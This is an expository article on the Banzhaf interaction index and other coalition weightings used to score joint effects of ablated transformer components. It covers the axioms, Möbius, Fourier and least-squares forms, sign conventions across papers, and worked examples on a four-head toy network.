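# The Banzhaf interaction index and other coalition weightings for joint effects

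## Background: ablation runs as coalitions and the joint effect of a pair

The Banzhaf interaction index, from cooperative game theory, measures how much more or less two members of a group achieve together than their separate contributions would suggest. This difference usually depends on which other members are present, so the index averages it over every possible combination of the other members, weighting each combination equally. Other indices average the same differences with different weights. The best known, the Shapley interaction index, gives each size of combination the same total weight.

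Researchers see the same dependence when they switch off parts of a neural network and measure how its performance changes. Switching off two parts together often lowers performance by more or less than the sum of the two separate drops, and the difference depends on which other parts are still running. To describe the pair's joint effect with one number, researchers must decide how much weight to give each set of running parts, and different weightings can lead to different conclusions about the same pair.

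### From ablation runs to a value function

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (an MLP), which works on each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read. Because the outputs simply add, removing one is easy. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does it with gates: the attention output of a layer becomes

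$$a=\sum_i \xi_i\, h_i W_i ,$$

where $h_iW_i$ is what head $i$ contributes and the gate $\xi_i$ is 1 or 0. Setting a gate to 0 deletes the head's direct contribution at every position and leaves the learned weights alone. This is ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the method, for heads, to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most of them mattered little.

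With $n$ components, each setting of the gates picks out the subset of components whose gates are set to 1. In game theory terms, the components are players and this subset is a coalition. A coalition $S$ is the set of components left intact in one run, with all the others ablated. Running the network in that state on some test inputs and scoring the result gives a number $v(S)$, and the rule that assigns a number to every coalition is the value function. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) calls any such rule a game and, unlike many textbooks, does not require the empty coalition to have value zero. This suits networks, since a model with every head ablated can still get some answers right by luck.

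The score can be accuracy. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write a model's accuracy on 200 held-out examples as a function of which components they have set to zero. Another common choice is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct next word minus its raw score for a particular wrong one. Higher is better for both, but a larger coalition does not always score higher. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removes increasingly long lists of components from small language models, and in 11 to 28 percent of cases, removing a longer list restored a prediction that removing a shorter one had broken.

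"Switched off" also needs a definition. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some reference data, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The argument for using the mean is that a network may never produce a zero in normal operation, so, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns, part of the damage measured with zero ablation may come from giving later layers an artificial input. In practice, however, the mean-ablation variants that *Thinking Sparks!* tried often barely separated one group of heads from another.

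How much the choice of ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the performance drops from zero and mean ablation of individual units. The two sets of drops correlate at 0.988 or above in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, apparently because its units' average activations are often far from zero. Researchers have done much of the work on interacting heads in GPT-2, so anyone who defines a value function for it should always say which ablation they used.

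### The pair effect and its many contexts

Take two components $i$ and $j$, and let the context $T$ be the set of *other* components that are intact. Four runs cover the possibilities for the pair: both intact, only $i$, only $j$, neither. The pair effect combines them:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})+v(T)-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\}).$$

Regrouping the terms shows that the pair effect is what $i$ adds when $j$ is present, $v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{j\})$, minus what $i$ adds when $j$ is absent, $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)$. Exchanging $i$ and $j$ leaves it unchanged. If it is zero, the effects of the two components add up in that context.

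A small artificial network will serve as the running example. It has four heads, A, B, C and D, and it succeeds ($v=1$) when C and D are both intact together with at least one of A and B. Otherwise it fails ($v=0$). A and B are backups for each other, while C and D are two links in a chain. Each pair has four contexts:

| Pair | Context | Both intact | First only | Second only | Neither | Pair effect |
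|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C, D | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The joint effect of A and B therefore has four values, one per context: 0, 0, 0 and −1. For C and D, the values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. In general, each of the other $n-2$ components is either intact or ablated, so every pair has $2^{n-2}$ contexts. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) used only ten heads of GPT-2 small, so they could run all 1,024 coalitions and compute 256 joint effects for each pair. The smallest model in Li and Subramani's study has 234 heads and blocks, which gives about $7\times10^{69}$ contexts per pair.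 Experiments at full scale therefore test only a tiny fraction of the coalitions. For example, *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) scores 1,152 heads from 200 ablation patterns, each of which removes about 5 percent of the heads.

To save computation, one can measure the joint effect in only one context. This is usually the context in which everything else is intact, because it needs only the normal model, two single ablations and one double ablation. In the example, this gives −1 for A and B and 1 for C and D, which is a reasonable description of both pairs. Measuring with everything else ablated instead gives 0 for both pairs, which hides the structure entirely.

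A pair's effect can also change sign between contexts. Marichal and Mathonet use a three-person majority vote, in which a motion passes with two votes. If the third person votes against, the motion needs both of the other votes, so their pair effect is +1. If the third person votes in favour, either of the other votes is enough, and the effect is −1. Neither context alone represents the pair, and the plain average of the two effects is zero. Any score for a pair therefore depends on how the contexts are weighted, even when one context gets all the weight. For A and B, weighting the four contexts equally gives −1/4, while giving each context size the same total weight gives −1/3.

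### Signs and names

A positive pair effect is called synergy, and a negative one is called redundancy. C and D are synergistic because neither is useful without the other. A and B are redundant because once one is present, the other adds nothing.

The literature does not keep to one set of signs, and a reader comparing papers has to watch two changes in bookkeeping. One is harmless. Many authors label a run by the components they ablated rather than those they left intact. For a pair this changes nothing: the run with both intact becomes the run with neither ablated, and both of those labels carry a plus sign, while the two mixed runs trade places and both carry a minus. (For a single component, or a group of three, the sign does flip.)

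The other change reverses every pair effect. Many authors record damage, the drop from the full model's score, instead of performance. Damage is $v(N)-v(S)$, where $N$ is the set of all components. The constant $v(N)$ enters the four-run formula twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels, and what remains is the pair effect with its sign turned round. With everything else intact,

$$\Delta_{ij}=\text{damage}(i)+\text{damage}(j)-\text{damage}(i,j).$$

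Ablating C or D alone does 1 unit of damage, and ablating both still does only 1, because removing either one already breaks the chain. The joint damage of this synergistic pair is therefore less than the sum of the individual damages. Ablating A or B alone does no damage, but ablating both does 1 unit, so the joint damage of this redundant pair is greater than the sum.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, defines "synergy" as joint damage minus the summed single damages. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, ablating attention heads had an effect of 5.557, ablating a set of MLP neurons 2.071, and ablating both 5.822. The difference is −1.806, which the paper reads as redundancy. Under the convention here it is a pair effect of +1.806 and counts as synergy. Both labels describe the same four runs. The paper's label refers to overlapping damage and the one here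 to overlapping contributions. (It is also a single measurement without a repeat, so the size of the number deserves little weight.)

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) also works with damage. In its task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, and the right answer is Mary. Some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, and later heads depend on them to keep John out of the answer. All 36 pairs with one head from each group have a negative cross-interaction, between −0.004 and −0.503. With the sign reversed, these pairs are synergistic, because their heads are links in a chain like C and D. When the heads that normally write the name are ablated, another head, L10H2, takes over part of their job, and its own effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. The interaction between L10H2 and that group is therefore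 +0.26, which is redundancy here.

The formula in *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) is exactly the pair effect on performance with everything else intact, but the paper's explanation of its sign is reversed. Under the formula, a positive value means that removing both neurons hurts performance less than the two separate removals added up, not more, as the paper states. Aghilar and colleagues measure a loss but also reverse the signs in their formula, so their results match the convention here without adjustment.

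### Möbius coefficients

Listing $2^n$ values is a clumsy way to describe a value function. An equivalent description splits $v$ into pieces that belong to particular sets. The Möbius coefficient of a set $S$ is

$$a(S)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|R|}\,v(R),$$

the part of $v(S)$ that belongs to $S$ as a whole and to none of its smaller subsets. Adding the coefficients of all subsets of $S$, including $S$ itself, gives back $v(S)$.

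For the four heads, let each letter stand for 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is not. "A or B" is then $A+B-AB$, and multiplying by $C$ and $D$ gives

$$v=ACD+BCD-ABCD.$$

Three coefficients are non-zero. ACD and BCD, the two minimal sets with which the model succeeds, each have coefficient 1. The full set ABCD has coefficient −1, because it contains both of them and the model would otherwise score 2.

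The pair effect of $i$ and $j$ in context $T$ is the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains both of them and otherwise draws only on $T$. For C and D in context A, only ACD qualifies, so the effect is 1. In context A and B, all three sets qualify, and the effect is $1+1-1=1$. For A and B, only ABCD can qualify, so their effect is −1 when the context contains both C and D, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of the pair itself is its effect in the empty context, which is 0 for both pairs. When we average over contexts, the weights we choose determine how much of each larger set's coefficient counts toward the pair.

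These coefficients, unlike pair effects, do depend on whether one labels runs by intact or by ablated components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, expand damage over ablated sets. Applied to the example, with small letters equal to 1 for an ablated head, their expansion reads

$$c+d+ab-cd-abc-abd+abcd.$$

The function is the same, but it now has seven terms instead of three, including terms for the pairs $ab$ and $cd$, because an expansion over ablated sets starts from the complete network, while one over intact sets starts from an empty one. Gong and colleagues want to find backup heads, which show up only after something else has failed, so starting from the complete network makes sense. They also prove that the change in a component's effect after removing a chosen set equals the sum of all the coefficients linking the component to that set. In the example,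 ablating A has an effect of 0 while B is intact and 1 once B is gone, and the single coefficient $ab=1$ accounts for the change.

### Origins in voting power

Averages over coalitions began as measures of voting power. In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by the chance of casting the deciding vote when the others vote at random. The idea was forgotten until John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965, in a critique of the weighted votes of the county board in Nassau County, New York. As he described the rules, three members had 9, 9 and 7 votes, three others had 3, 1 and 1, and a proposal needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, and the other three members could never change the result, so half the board had no voting power.

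Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published a different measure in 1954. They let the voters join a coalition one by one in random order and counted how often each voter turned a losing coalition into a winning one. This gives every coalition size the same total weight. In terms of a value function $v$, both measures average what one player adds, $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)$, and differ only in the weights.

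Averages for pairs of players came later than those for single players. Marichal and Mathonet trace the first average of pair effects to Guillermo Owen, who called it the "co-value" of a pair. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it as a measure of interaction, and Grabisch and Roubens then developed the general theory that produced the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices. In ablation, the players can be neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, which combines zero ablation with Shapley's weighting to find the neurons a network relies on most.

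## The Banzhaf interaction index: definition, axioms and equivalent forms

The Banzhaf interaction index scores a pair of components by the plain average of its pair effect over all $2^{n-2}$ contexts. The same recipe works for a group of any size. Let $S$ be a group of $s$ components, and let the context $T$ be a set of intact components outside the group. The group's effect in that context is

$$\Delta_S(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{s-|L|}\,v(T\cup L),$$

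a sum over the $2^s$ ways of keeping some members of the group intact and ablating the rest. For a single component, this is what the component adds to the context. For a pair, it is the pair effect. For three components, it is the pair effect of two of them with the third intact, minus their pair effect with the third ablated. The index is the mean over all contexts:

$$I_B(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S(T).$$

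When $S$ is a single component, this is the Banzhaf value, the voting-power measure that Penrose and Banzhaf arrived at separately.

In the four-head network, A and B score −1/4, while C and D score 3/4. A and C need each other only when D is intact and B is not there to replace A. This happens in one context out of four, and their score is 1/4. The full list is short, because many groups play the same role:

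| Group | Number of such groups | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 2 | 1/8 |
| C or D alone | 2 | 3/8 |
| A and B | 1 | −1/4 |
| C and D | 1 | 3/4 |
| One of A, B with one of C, D | 4 | 1/4 |
| A and B with one of C, D | 2 | −1/2 |
| C and D with one of A, B | 2 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1 | −1 |

The formula also gives a score to the empty group. It is the mean of $v$ over all sixteen coalitions, here 3/16.

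### The axioms

The indices that Owen proposed in 1972 and Murofushi and Soneda in 1993 covered only pairs. According to Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch extended Murofushi and Soneda's index to groups of any size, using Shapley's weights. Roubens defined a corresponding index using Banzhaf's weights and presented it at a meeting on decision methods in Brussels in October 1996. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, then derived both indices from axioms, which are properties that a reasonable score should have.

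Write $I^v(S)$ for the score of group $S$ under the value function $v$. The first axiom is linearity:

$$I^{\alpha v+\beta w}(S)=\alpha\,I^v(S)+\beta\,I^w(S).$$

If researchers score a network by its mean accuracy on two tasks, each interaction is the mean of that interaction's values on the two tasks.

Under the dummy axiom, if a component $i$ adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition, its own score must be $c$ and every larger group that contains it must score 0. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) use the name for the special case $c=0$, where the component adds nothing to any coalition.

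Symmetry means that the index does not depend on how the components are labelled. If $\pi$ relabels the components and $\pi v$ is the same value function with the new labels, then $I^{\pi v}(\pi S)=I^v(S)$. In the example, A and B are interchangeable, so the pairs $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ must have the same index.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024) explain in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that linearity and the dummy axiom make the score a weighted sum of the group's effects in its contexts. Symmetry makes the weights depend only on the sizes of the group and the context, and a further condition rules out negative weights. Many weightings satisfy all these conditions, and none of the conditions connects the weights for pairs with the weights for single components.

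The recursive axiom makes that connection. For any member $j$ of a group of two or more,

$$I^v(S)=I^{v_{+j}}(S\setminus j)-I^{v_{-j}}(S\setminus j),$$

where $v_{+j}(T)=v(T\cup j)-v(j)$ describes the network with $j$ always intact and $v_{-j}(T)=v(T)$ describes it with $j$ always ablated. For C and D, take $j=D$. With D intact, C has a Banzhaf value of 3/4, because it matters whenever A or B is intact. With D ablated, C has a value of 0. The difference is 3/4, the score of the pair. Once the scores of single components are fixed, repeating this step fixes the scores of all groups. Starting from Banzhaf values gives the Banzhaf interaction index, and starting from Shapley values gives the Shapley interaction index.

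Tsai and colleagues find the recursive axiom less natural than the others, and Gevaert and Saeys report the complaint that its only purpose is to make the answer unique. They prefer a replacement from Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), based on partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members add nothing unless all of them are present, so it behaves like a single player. The replacement axiom says that a partnership's interaction score should equal the score it would have as a single player. C and D form a partnership, since neither achieves anything without the other. Treated as one player, they have a Banzhaf value of 3/4, which again equals their pair score. This axiom is easier to defend than the recursive one, and together with linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom for partnerships it leads to the same two indices.

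### Merging two components

What separates the Banzhaf index from the Shapley index is 2-efficiency. Suppose a researcher puts components $i$ and $j$ on one switch, so that they are always intact together or ablated together. Call the merged component $q$ and the resulting value function $v'$. Then, for every group $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$,

$$I^{v}(S\cup\{i\})+I^{v}(S\cup\{j\})=I^{v'}(S\cup\{q\}).$$

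When $S$ is empty, the merged component's score is the sum of the two original scores, so merging C and D gives $3/8+3/8=3/4$. The general version also covers interactions with other components. For example, the interaction between A and the merged CD is $1/2$, the sum of $1/4$ for A and C and $1/4$ for A and D.

A short calculation shows why this axiom forces equal weights. Take a context $T$ without $i$ and $j$. The score of $i$ includes its contribution to $T$ and its contribution to $T\cup j$, and the score of $j$ includes the two mirror-image contributions. If contexts of size $t$ have weight $w_t$, the part of the two scores that comes from $T$ adds up to

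$$2w_{t+1}\,v(T\cup ij)-2w_t\,v(T)+(w_t-w_{t+1})\bigl[v(T\cup i)+v(T\cup j)\bigr].$$

The merged component is either wholly present or wholly absent, so its score cannot depend on $v(T\cup i)$ or $v(T\cup j)$. These terms cancel for every value function only if $w_t=w_{t+1}$. This must hold for every context size $t$, so all contexts get the same weight.

Shapley's weights fail the test. C and D have Shapley values of 5/12 each, or 5/6 in total, but the merged component has a Shapley value of only 2/3. Shapley values do satisfy efficiency, meaning that the scores of all single components add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.

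2-efficiency is attractive for ablation studies because researchers choose what counts as one component. They may give two heads separate switches or one shared switch, and they would like the heads' total importance to be the same either way. However, the axiom covers only mergers of two. In the three-person majority vote, each voter has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If two of them merge, the bloc has a value of 1, as the axiom requires, but it now decides every vote, so the third voter's value drops from 1/2 to 0. Merging all three gives a value of 1, not the original total of 3/2. The score of a whole layer therefore need not equal the sum of its heads' scores.

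### An axiomatisation for machine learning

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* for using the Banzhaf index to explain a model's predictions. Their players are input features rather than heads, but the formula for the index is the same. They remove a feature by setting it to a baseline value, so $v(S)$ is the prediction with the features in $S$ at their true values and the rest at the baseline, minus the prediction for the baseline input.

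Patel and colleagues keep symmetry and 2-efficiency but replace linearity, the dummy axiom and the recursive axiom with a limit condition and monotonicity. The limit condition sets the score of the set of all players to its effect in its only context, so $I^v(N)=\Delta_N(\varnothing)$. Monotonicity requires that, for two value functions $v$ and $w$, if the effect of a group $S$ under $v$ is at least as large as under $w$ in every context, and strictly larger in some context, then $I^v(S)>I^w(S)$. If the effects are equal in every context, the scores must be equal too. Patel and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only index with all four properties.

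A simple chain illustrates the main step of the proof. Suppose a network has value $c$ when all $r$ heads in a chain are intact and 0 otherwise. By the limit condition, the complete chain scores $c$. Putting two heads of a three-head chain on one switch merges them, leaving a chain of two that scores $c$ as a pair. By 2-efficiency, this $c$ is the sum of two pair scores in the original chain. These are equal by symmetry, so each pair scores $c/2$. The paper's worked example gives $c$ for such a pair, but the correct value is $c/2$. Another merger shows that each single head scores $c/4$. In general, each head left out of the group halves the score. The rest of the proof extends the result to all value functions, since each is a sum of such chains with positive or negative coefficients.

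One argument for 2-efficiency concerns how text is split into tokens. In a movie review, one program may keep "isn't" as a single token, while another splits it into "is" and "n't". Under 2-efficiency, the influences of the two pieces add up to the influence of the whole word, so the explanation does not depend on how the word was split.

Any index that averages group effects with strictly positive weights depending only on size satisfies symmetry, the limit condition and monotonicity. The Shapley interaction index is one example. Only 2-efficiency distinguishes the Banzhaf index from these others, just as in the older axiomatisation. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to use equal weights to someone who cares about what happens when players merge, but it offers little to someone who has a fixed set of heads and will never merge any.

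### The Möbius form

The halving in the chain example holds in general. As with pairs, a group's effect in context $T$ adds up the Möbius coefficients of the sets that contain the group and otherwise draw only on $T$. Take one such set $R$, of size $t$. Its coefficient $a(R)$ counts only in contexts that include all $t-s$ members of $R$ outside the group. Each of these members is intact in half of the contexts, so all of them are intact together in a fraction $1/2^{t-s}$. Hence

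$$I_B(S)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{a(R)}{2^{\,t-s}}.$$

The four-head network has the polynomial $v=ACD+BCD-ABCD$. For the pair C and D, the terms ACD and BCD contribute 1/2 each and ABCD contributes −1/4, for a total of 3/4. For A and B, only ABCD contributes, so the total is −1/4. For A and C, ACD contributes 1/2 and ABCD contributes −1/4, for a total of 1/4.

Grabisch and colleagues also give a form, which they credit to Roubens, that avoids listing contexts. The index is the derivative of the polynomial with respect to all members of the group, with every remaining variable set to 1/2. For C and D, the derivative is $A+B-AB$, which equals 3/4 when A and B are 1/2.

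The Möbius form does not include the number of components, so adding a hundred inert heads to the network would enormously increase the number of contexts but leave every score unchanged. The form also shows how quickly the weight on a set's coefficient shrinks as the set grows. For a set of ten heads, only 1/256 of the coefficient counts toward the score of each pair inside it, compared with 1/9 under Shapley's weights.

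### The Fourier form

A second way to split up $v$ uses parity functions instead of chains. The parity function of a set $S$ is +1 for coalitions that contain an even number of its members and −1 for coalitions that contain an odd number. The Fourier coefficient

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{R\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap R|}\,v(R)$$

is the average of $v$ times this function, and $v$ is the sum of all parity functions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use this definition in a method that searches for interactions among a language model's inputs or attention heads.

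To get from here to the Banzhaf index, see what happens to the parity function of a set $R$ when a component $i$ goes from ablated to intact. If $i$ belongs to $R$, the function changes sign, so the change is −2 times its old value. If $i$ does not belong to $R$, nothing changes. For all $s$ members of a group $S$, the combined effect is therefore $(-2)^s$ times the parity function if $R$ contains the whole group, and 0 otherwise. Now average over contexts. If $R$ has any member outside $S$, that member is intact in half of the contexts and the signs cancel. Only $R=S$ survives, and

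$$I_B(S)=(-2)^s F(S).$$

The four-head network succeeds with only three coalitions: ACD, BCD and ABCD. All three contain both C and D, so each counts as +1 for that pair. This gives $F(CD)=3/16$ and a Banzhaf score of $4\times 3/16=3/4$. For A and B, ACD and BCD each count as −1 because they contain exactly one of the two heads, and ABCD counts as +1 because it contains both, so $F(AB)=-1/16$ and the score is −1/4.

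The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* gives the Banzhaf interaction as $-2F(T)$, which is correct only for single components. For C and D it would give −3/8, which is half the correct size and has the wrong sign, so a synergistic pair would look redundant. *SPEX*, an earlier paper from the same group (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), gives the correct factor, $(-2)^s$.

### Do the scores have to add up?

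A common objection to Banzhaf scores is that they need not add up to the value they are supposed to explain. In the majority vote, the three Banzhaf values add up to 3/2, although a unanimous vote is worth 1. The four single-head scores in the running example add up to 1, but this is a coincidence, as the calculation below shows.

For interactions, the objection also applies to the Shapley index. Tsai and colleagues define interaction efficiency as the requirement that the scores of all nonempty groups up to the chosen maximum size add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The Shapley values of single components already add up to this total, so the scores of the larger groups would have to sum to zero, and in general they do not. In the four-head network, the Shapley interaction scores of the six pairs add up to 1, and so do the scores of the single heads, which makes the total 2, twice the value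 of the network.

For a chain of ten heads with a total worth of 1, the Banzhaf scores of all groups add up to about 58 and the Shapley interaction scores to about 186. The Shapley interaction index is efficient only for single components, whose scores add up to the total worth.

Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. Gevaert and Saeys point out that in game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players. Paying two players individually and then again as a pair would make no sense, so interaction scores there are extra information, not shares of the payoff. In machine learning, they argue, one may well want to divide a model's behaviour between single parts and groups. The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies interaction efficiency, but it scores groups below the maximum size only in the empty context. With a maximum size of three, the pairs {A, B} and {C, D} would both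 score 0.

Banzhaf scores do contain the total, with a different rule for adding them. Setting the coalition to $N$ in the Fourier expansion and replacing each $F$ by the matching Banzhaf score gives

$$v(N)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\frac{I_B(T)}{2^{\,t}}.$$

The expansion for the empty coalition has the same terms, but with a minus sign for groups of odd size. In the difference $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the terms for groups of even size cancel, leaving the sum of the single scores, plus a quarter of the sum of the triple scores, plus a sixteenth of the sum for groups of five, and so on. In the majority vote, the single scores total 3/2 and the triple scores total −2, which gives $3/2-2/4=1$. In the four-head network, the triple scores sum to zero, which is why the single scores alone gave the correct total. The objection is right that Banzhaf scores are not shares of a total, but the scores for groups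 of all sizes together still determine it.

### The least-squares form

The third form comes from approximation. Let $x_i$ be 1 when component $i$ is intact and 0 when it is not, and look for the polynomial $g$ of degree at most $k$ that minimises

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2.$$

The Banzhaf interaction index can also be obtained by fitting a polynomial of degree at most $k$ to the values of all coalitions by least squares, with every coalition weighted equally. With $k=1$, the polynomial gives each component a fixed contribution, and $k=2$ adds a term for each pair. Hammer and Holzman found the best polynomial for these two cases in 1992, and Grabisch and colleagues found it for every $k$. The coefficient of a group of exactly $k$ components in the best polynomial is that group's Banzhaf interaction score. A researcher who fits an ordinary quadratic regression to the complete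 set of ablation runs can thus read the Banzhaf scores of all pairs from the coefficients of the product terms.

The Fourier form makes the proof short. Any two different parity functions agree on half of the coalitions and disagree on the other half, so their product sums to zero, which means they are orthogonal. The best approximation therefore keeps the coefficient $F(T)$ for every set $T$ of size up to $k$ and drops the rest. The parity function of $T$ is the product of $1-2x_i$ over the members of $T$. For a group $S$ of size $k$, the product of all $x_i$ in $S$ appears in only one of the parity functions kept, that of $S$, where its coefficient is $(-2)^k$. The fitted coefficient is therefore $(-2)^kF(S)$, the Banzhaf score.

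### What orthogonality buys

The chains behind the Möbius coefficients are not orthogonal. (Patel and colleagues call them an orthonormal basis, but their proof uses only the fact that every value function is a unique sum of chains.) The functions "A is intact" and "A and C are intact" are 1 together on a quarter of the coalitions and never have opposite signs, so some of the variation they explain could be attributed to either one. Adding triples to a regression on chains therefore changes the coefficients of the pairs, while adding them to a regression on parity functions does not.

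A second benefit is that the variance of $v$ over all coalitions splits into a sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set. In the four-head network, the variance is 39/256. Single heads account for 20/256, pairs for 14/256, triples for 4/256 and the group of four for 1/256. A model with only single-head contributions explains 51 percent of the variance in performance, and adding pairs raises this to 87 percent. For a real network, the same division would show whether pair scores describe most of the joint behaviour.

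Marichal and Mathonet use this to define a normalised score. They divide the Banzhaf score by $2^s$ and by the standard deviation of $v$, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The result is 0.48 for C and D, and −0.16 for A and B. Multiplying $v$ by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the normalised score. Unlike raw Banzhaf scores, normalised scores can therefore be compared between a study that measures accuracy in percent and one that measures logit differences.

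Orthogonality also limits the effect of noisy measurements. Kang and colleagues note that small errors in $v$ stay small in the Fourier coefficients but can grow in the Möbius coefficients, and they say this growth is why an earlier algorithm that used Möbius coefficients failed in practice.

### Faith-Banzhaf below its top order

Tsai and colleagues use the whole fitted polynomial as an explanation, including the coefficients below the highest degree. They choose a maximum group size $\ell$, fit the polynomial of degree $\ell$ with equal weights and call all its coefficients the Faith-Banzhaf index. For three or more players, the Faith-Banzhaf index is the only index obtained from such a least-squares fit, with equal or unequal weights, that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency.

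For groups of size $\ell$, Faith-Banzhaf and Banzhaf scores are identical. For smaller groups, they differ, because the parity functions of larger sets also contribute to the smaller products. In terms of Banzhaf scores, the coefficient of $S$ is

$$\sum_{T\supseteq S,\; t\le \ell}\left(-\tfrac12\right)^{t-s} I_B(T).$$

Head C has a Banzhaf score of 3/8 for every $\ell$. Its Faith-Banzhaf score is 3/8 for $\ell=1$, −1/4 for $\ell=2$, −1/8 for $\ell=3$ and 0 for $\ell=4$. The Banzhaf score is the average effect of C over all contexts, while the Faith-Banzhaf score is the fitted effect of C when everything else is ablated. The fitted effect can be negative even though keeping C intact never hurts the network, because the fit approximates all sixteen coalitions at once and can get this effect wrong.

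Tsai and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Banzhaf index and Faith-Banzhaf with a team of eleven people. A team of $m\ge2$ people produces $m$ units of output, minus $p$ for every pair in it, while one person alone produces nothing. With $p=0.2$, the Banzhaf score is only 0.009 for each person and −0.21 for each pair. Tsai and colleagues count this against the Banzhaf index, because the scores make it seem that people can only harm the team. Faith-Banzhaf with $\ell=2$ gives each person 1.08 and each pair −0.21, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule that generated the data, so it is better for reconstructing that rule. But the Banzhaf score is better for predicting what one more person would add to a typical team. On average, a new member joins five others, and the five conflicts cancel the one unit of output that the member brings.

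Including triples in the fit changes the coefficients of pairs too. With $\ell=2$, A and B have a coefficient of −1/4, the correct Banzhaf score for two heads that replace each other. With $\ell=3$, the coefficient is +1/4, so the redundant pair appears synergistic. The redundancy is now in the coefficients of the triples ABC and ABD, which are −1/2 each. Applying the halving rule of the Möbius form to the fitted coefficients gives $1/4-1/4-1/4=-1/4$, the correct score. This conversion recovers the exact Banzhaf score for every group that the fit includes, so researchers who fit higher-order terms should apply it before they call a pair synergistic or redundant.

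## Weighted Banzhaf interactions and the family of coalition weightings

Equal weights follow from an axiom about merging components. A researcher who never merges components can drop this axiom, which allows many other weightings. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal describe the whole family of scores that average the group effect with weights that depend only on the size of the context. They call these scores cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. "Cardinal" refers to the size of the context, and "probabilistic" to the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

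### Weights by context size

Take a group $S$ of $s$ components, and let $m=n-s$ be the number of other components. If $w_t$ is the weight of a single context with $t$ intact components, the index is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} w_t\,\Delta_S(T),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{m}\binom{m}{t}w_t=1.$$

There are $\binom{m}{t}$ contexts of size $t$, so together they have weight $W_t=\binom{m}{t}w_t$. If $d_t$ is the mean group effect over these contexts, the index is $\sum_t W_t d_t$. Choosing an index therefore means choosing a probability distribution over context sizes. For single components, these indices are the semivalues. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) lists several in this form: the Shapley value has a uniform distribution over sizes, the Banzhaf value has a binomial one, and leave-one-out scoring puts all the weight on the largest size.

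The weights of a single context for the four main interaction indices are:

| Index | Weight $w_t$ of one context with $t$ intact components |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf | $1/2^m$ |
| Shapley | $1\big/\left[(m+1)\binom{m}{t}\right]$ |
| Chaining | $s\big/\left[(s+t)\binom{n}{s+t}\right]$ |
| Weighted Banzhaf | $p^t(1-p)^{m-t}$ |

The Shapley weights give each of the $m+1$ sizes a total of $1/(m+1)$ and divide it equally among the contexts of that size. The chaining index comes from Marichal and Roubens's *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. Suppose all components start ablated and a researcher restores them one at a time in random order, stopping once every member of the group is restored. The other components restored by then form the context, and the chaining index is the mean group effect over all $n!$ orders. For a single component, this is the Shapley value.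 For larger groups, the chaining index gives more weight to large contexts, because the last of several members tends to be restored late.

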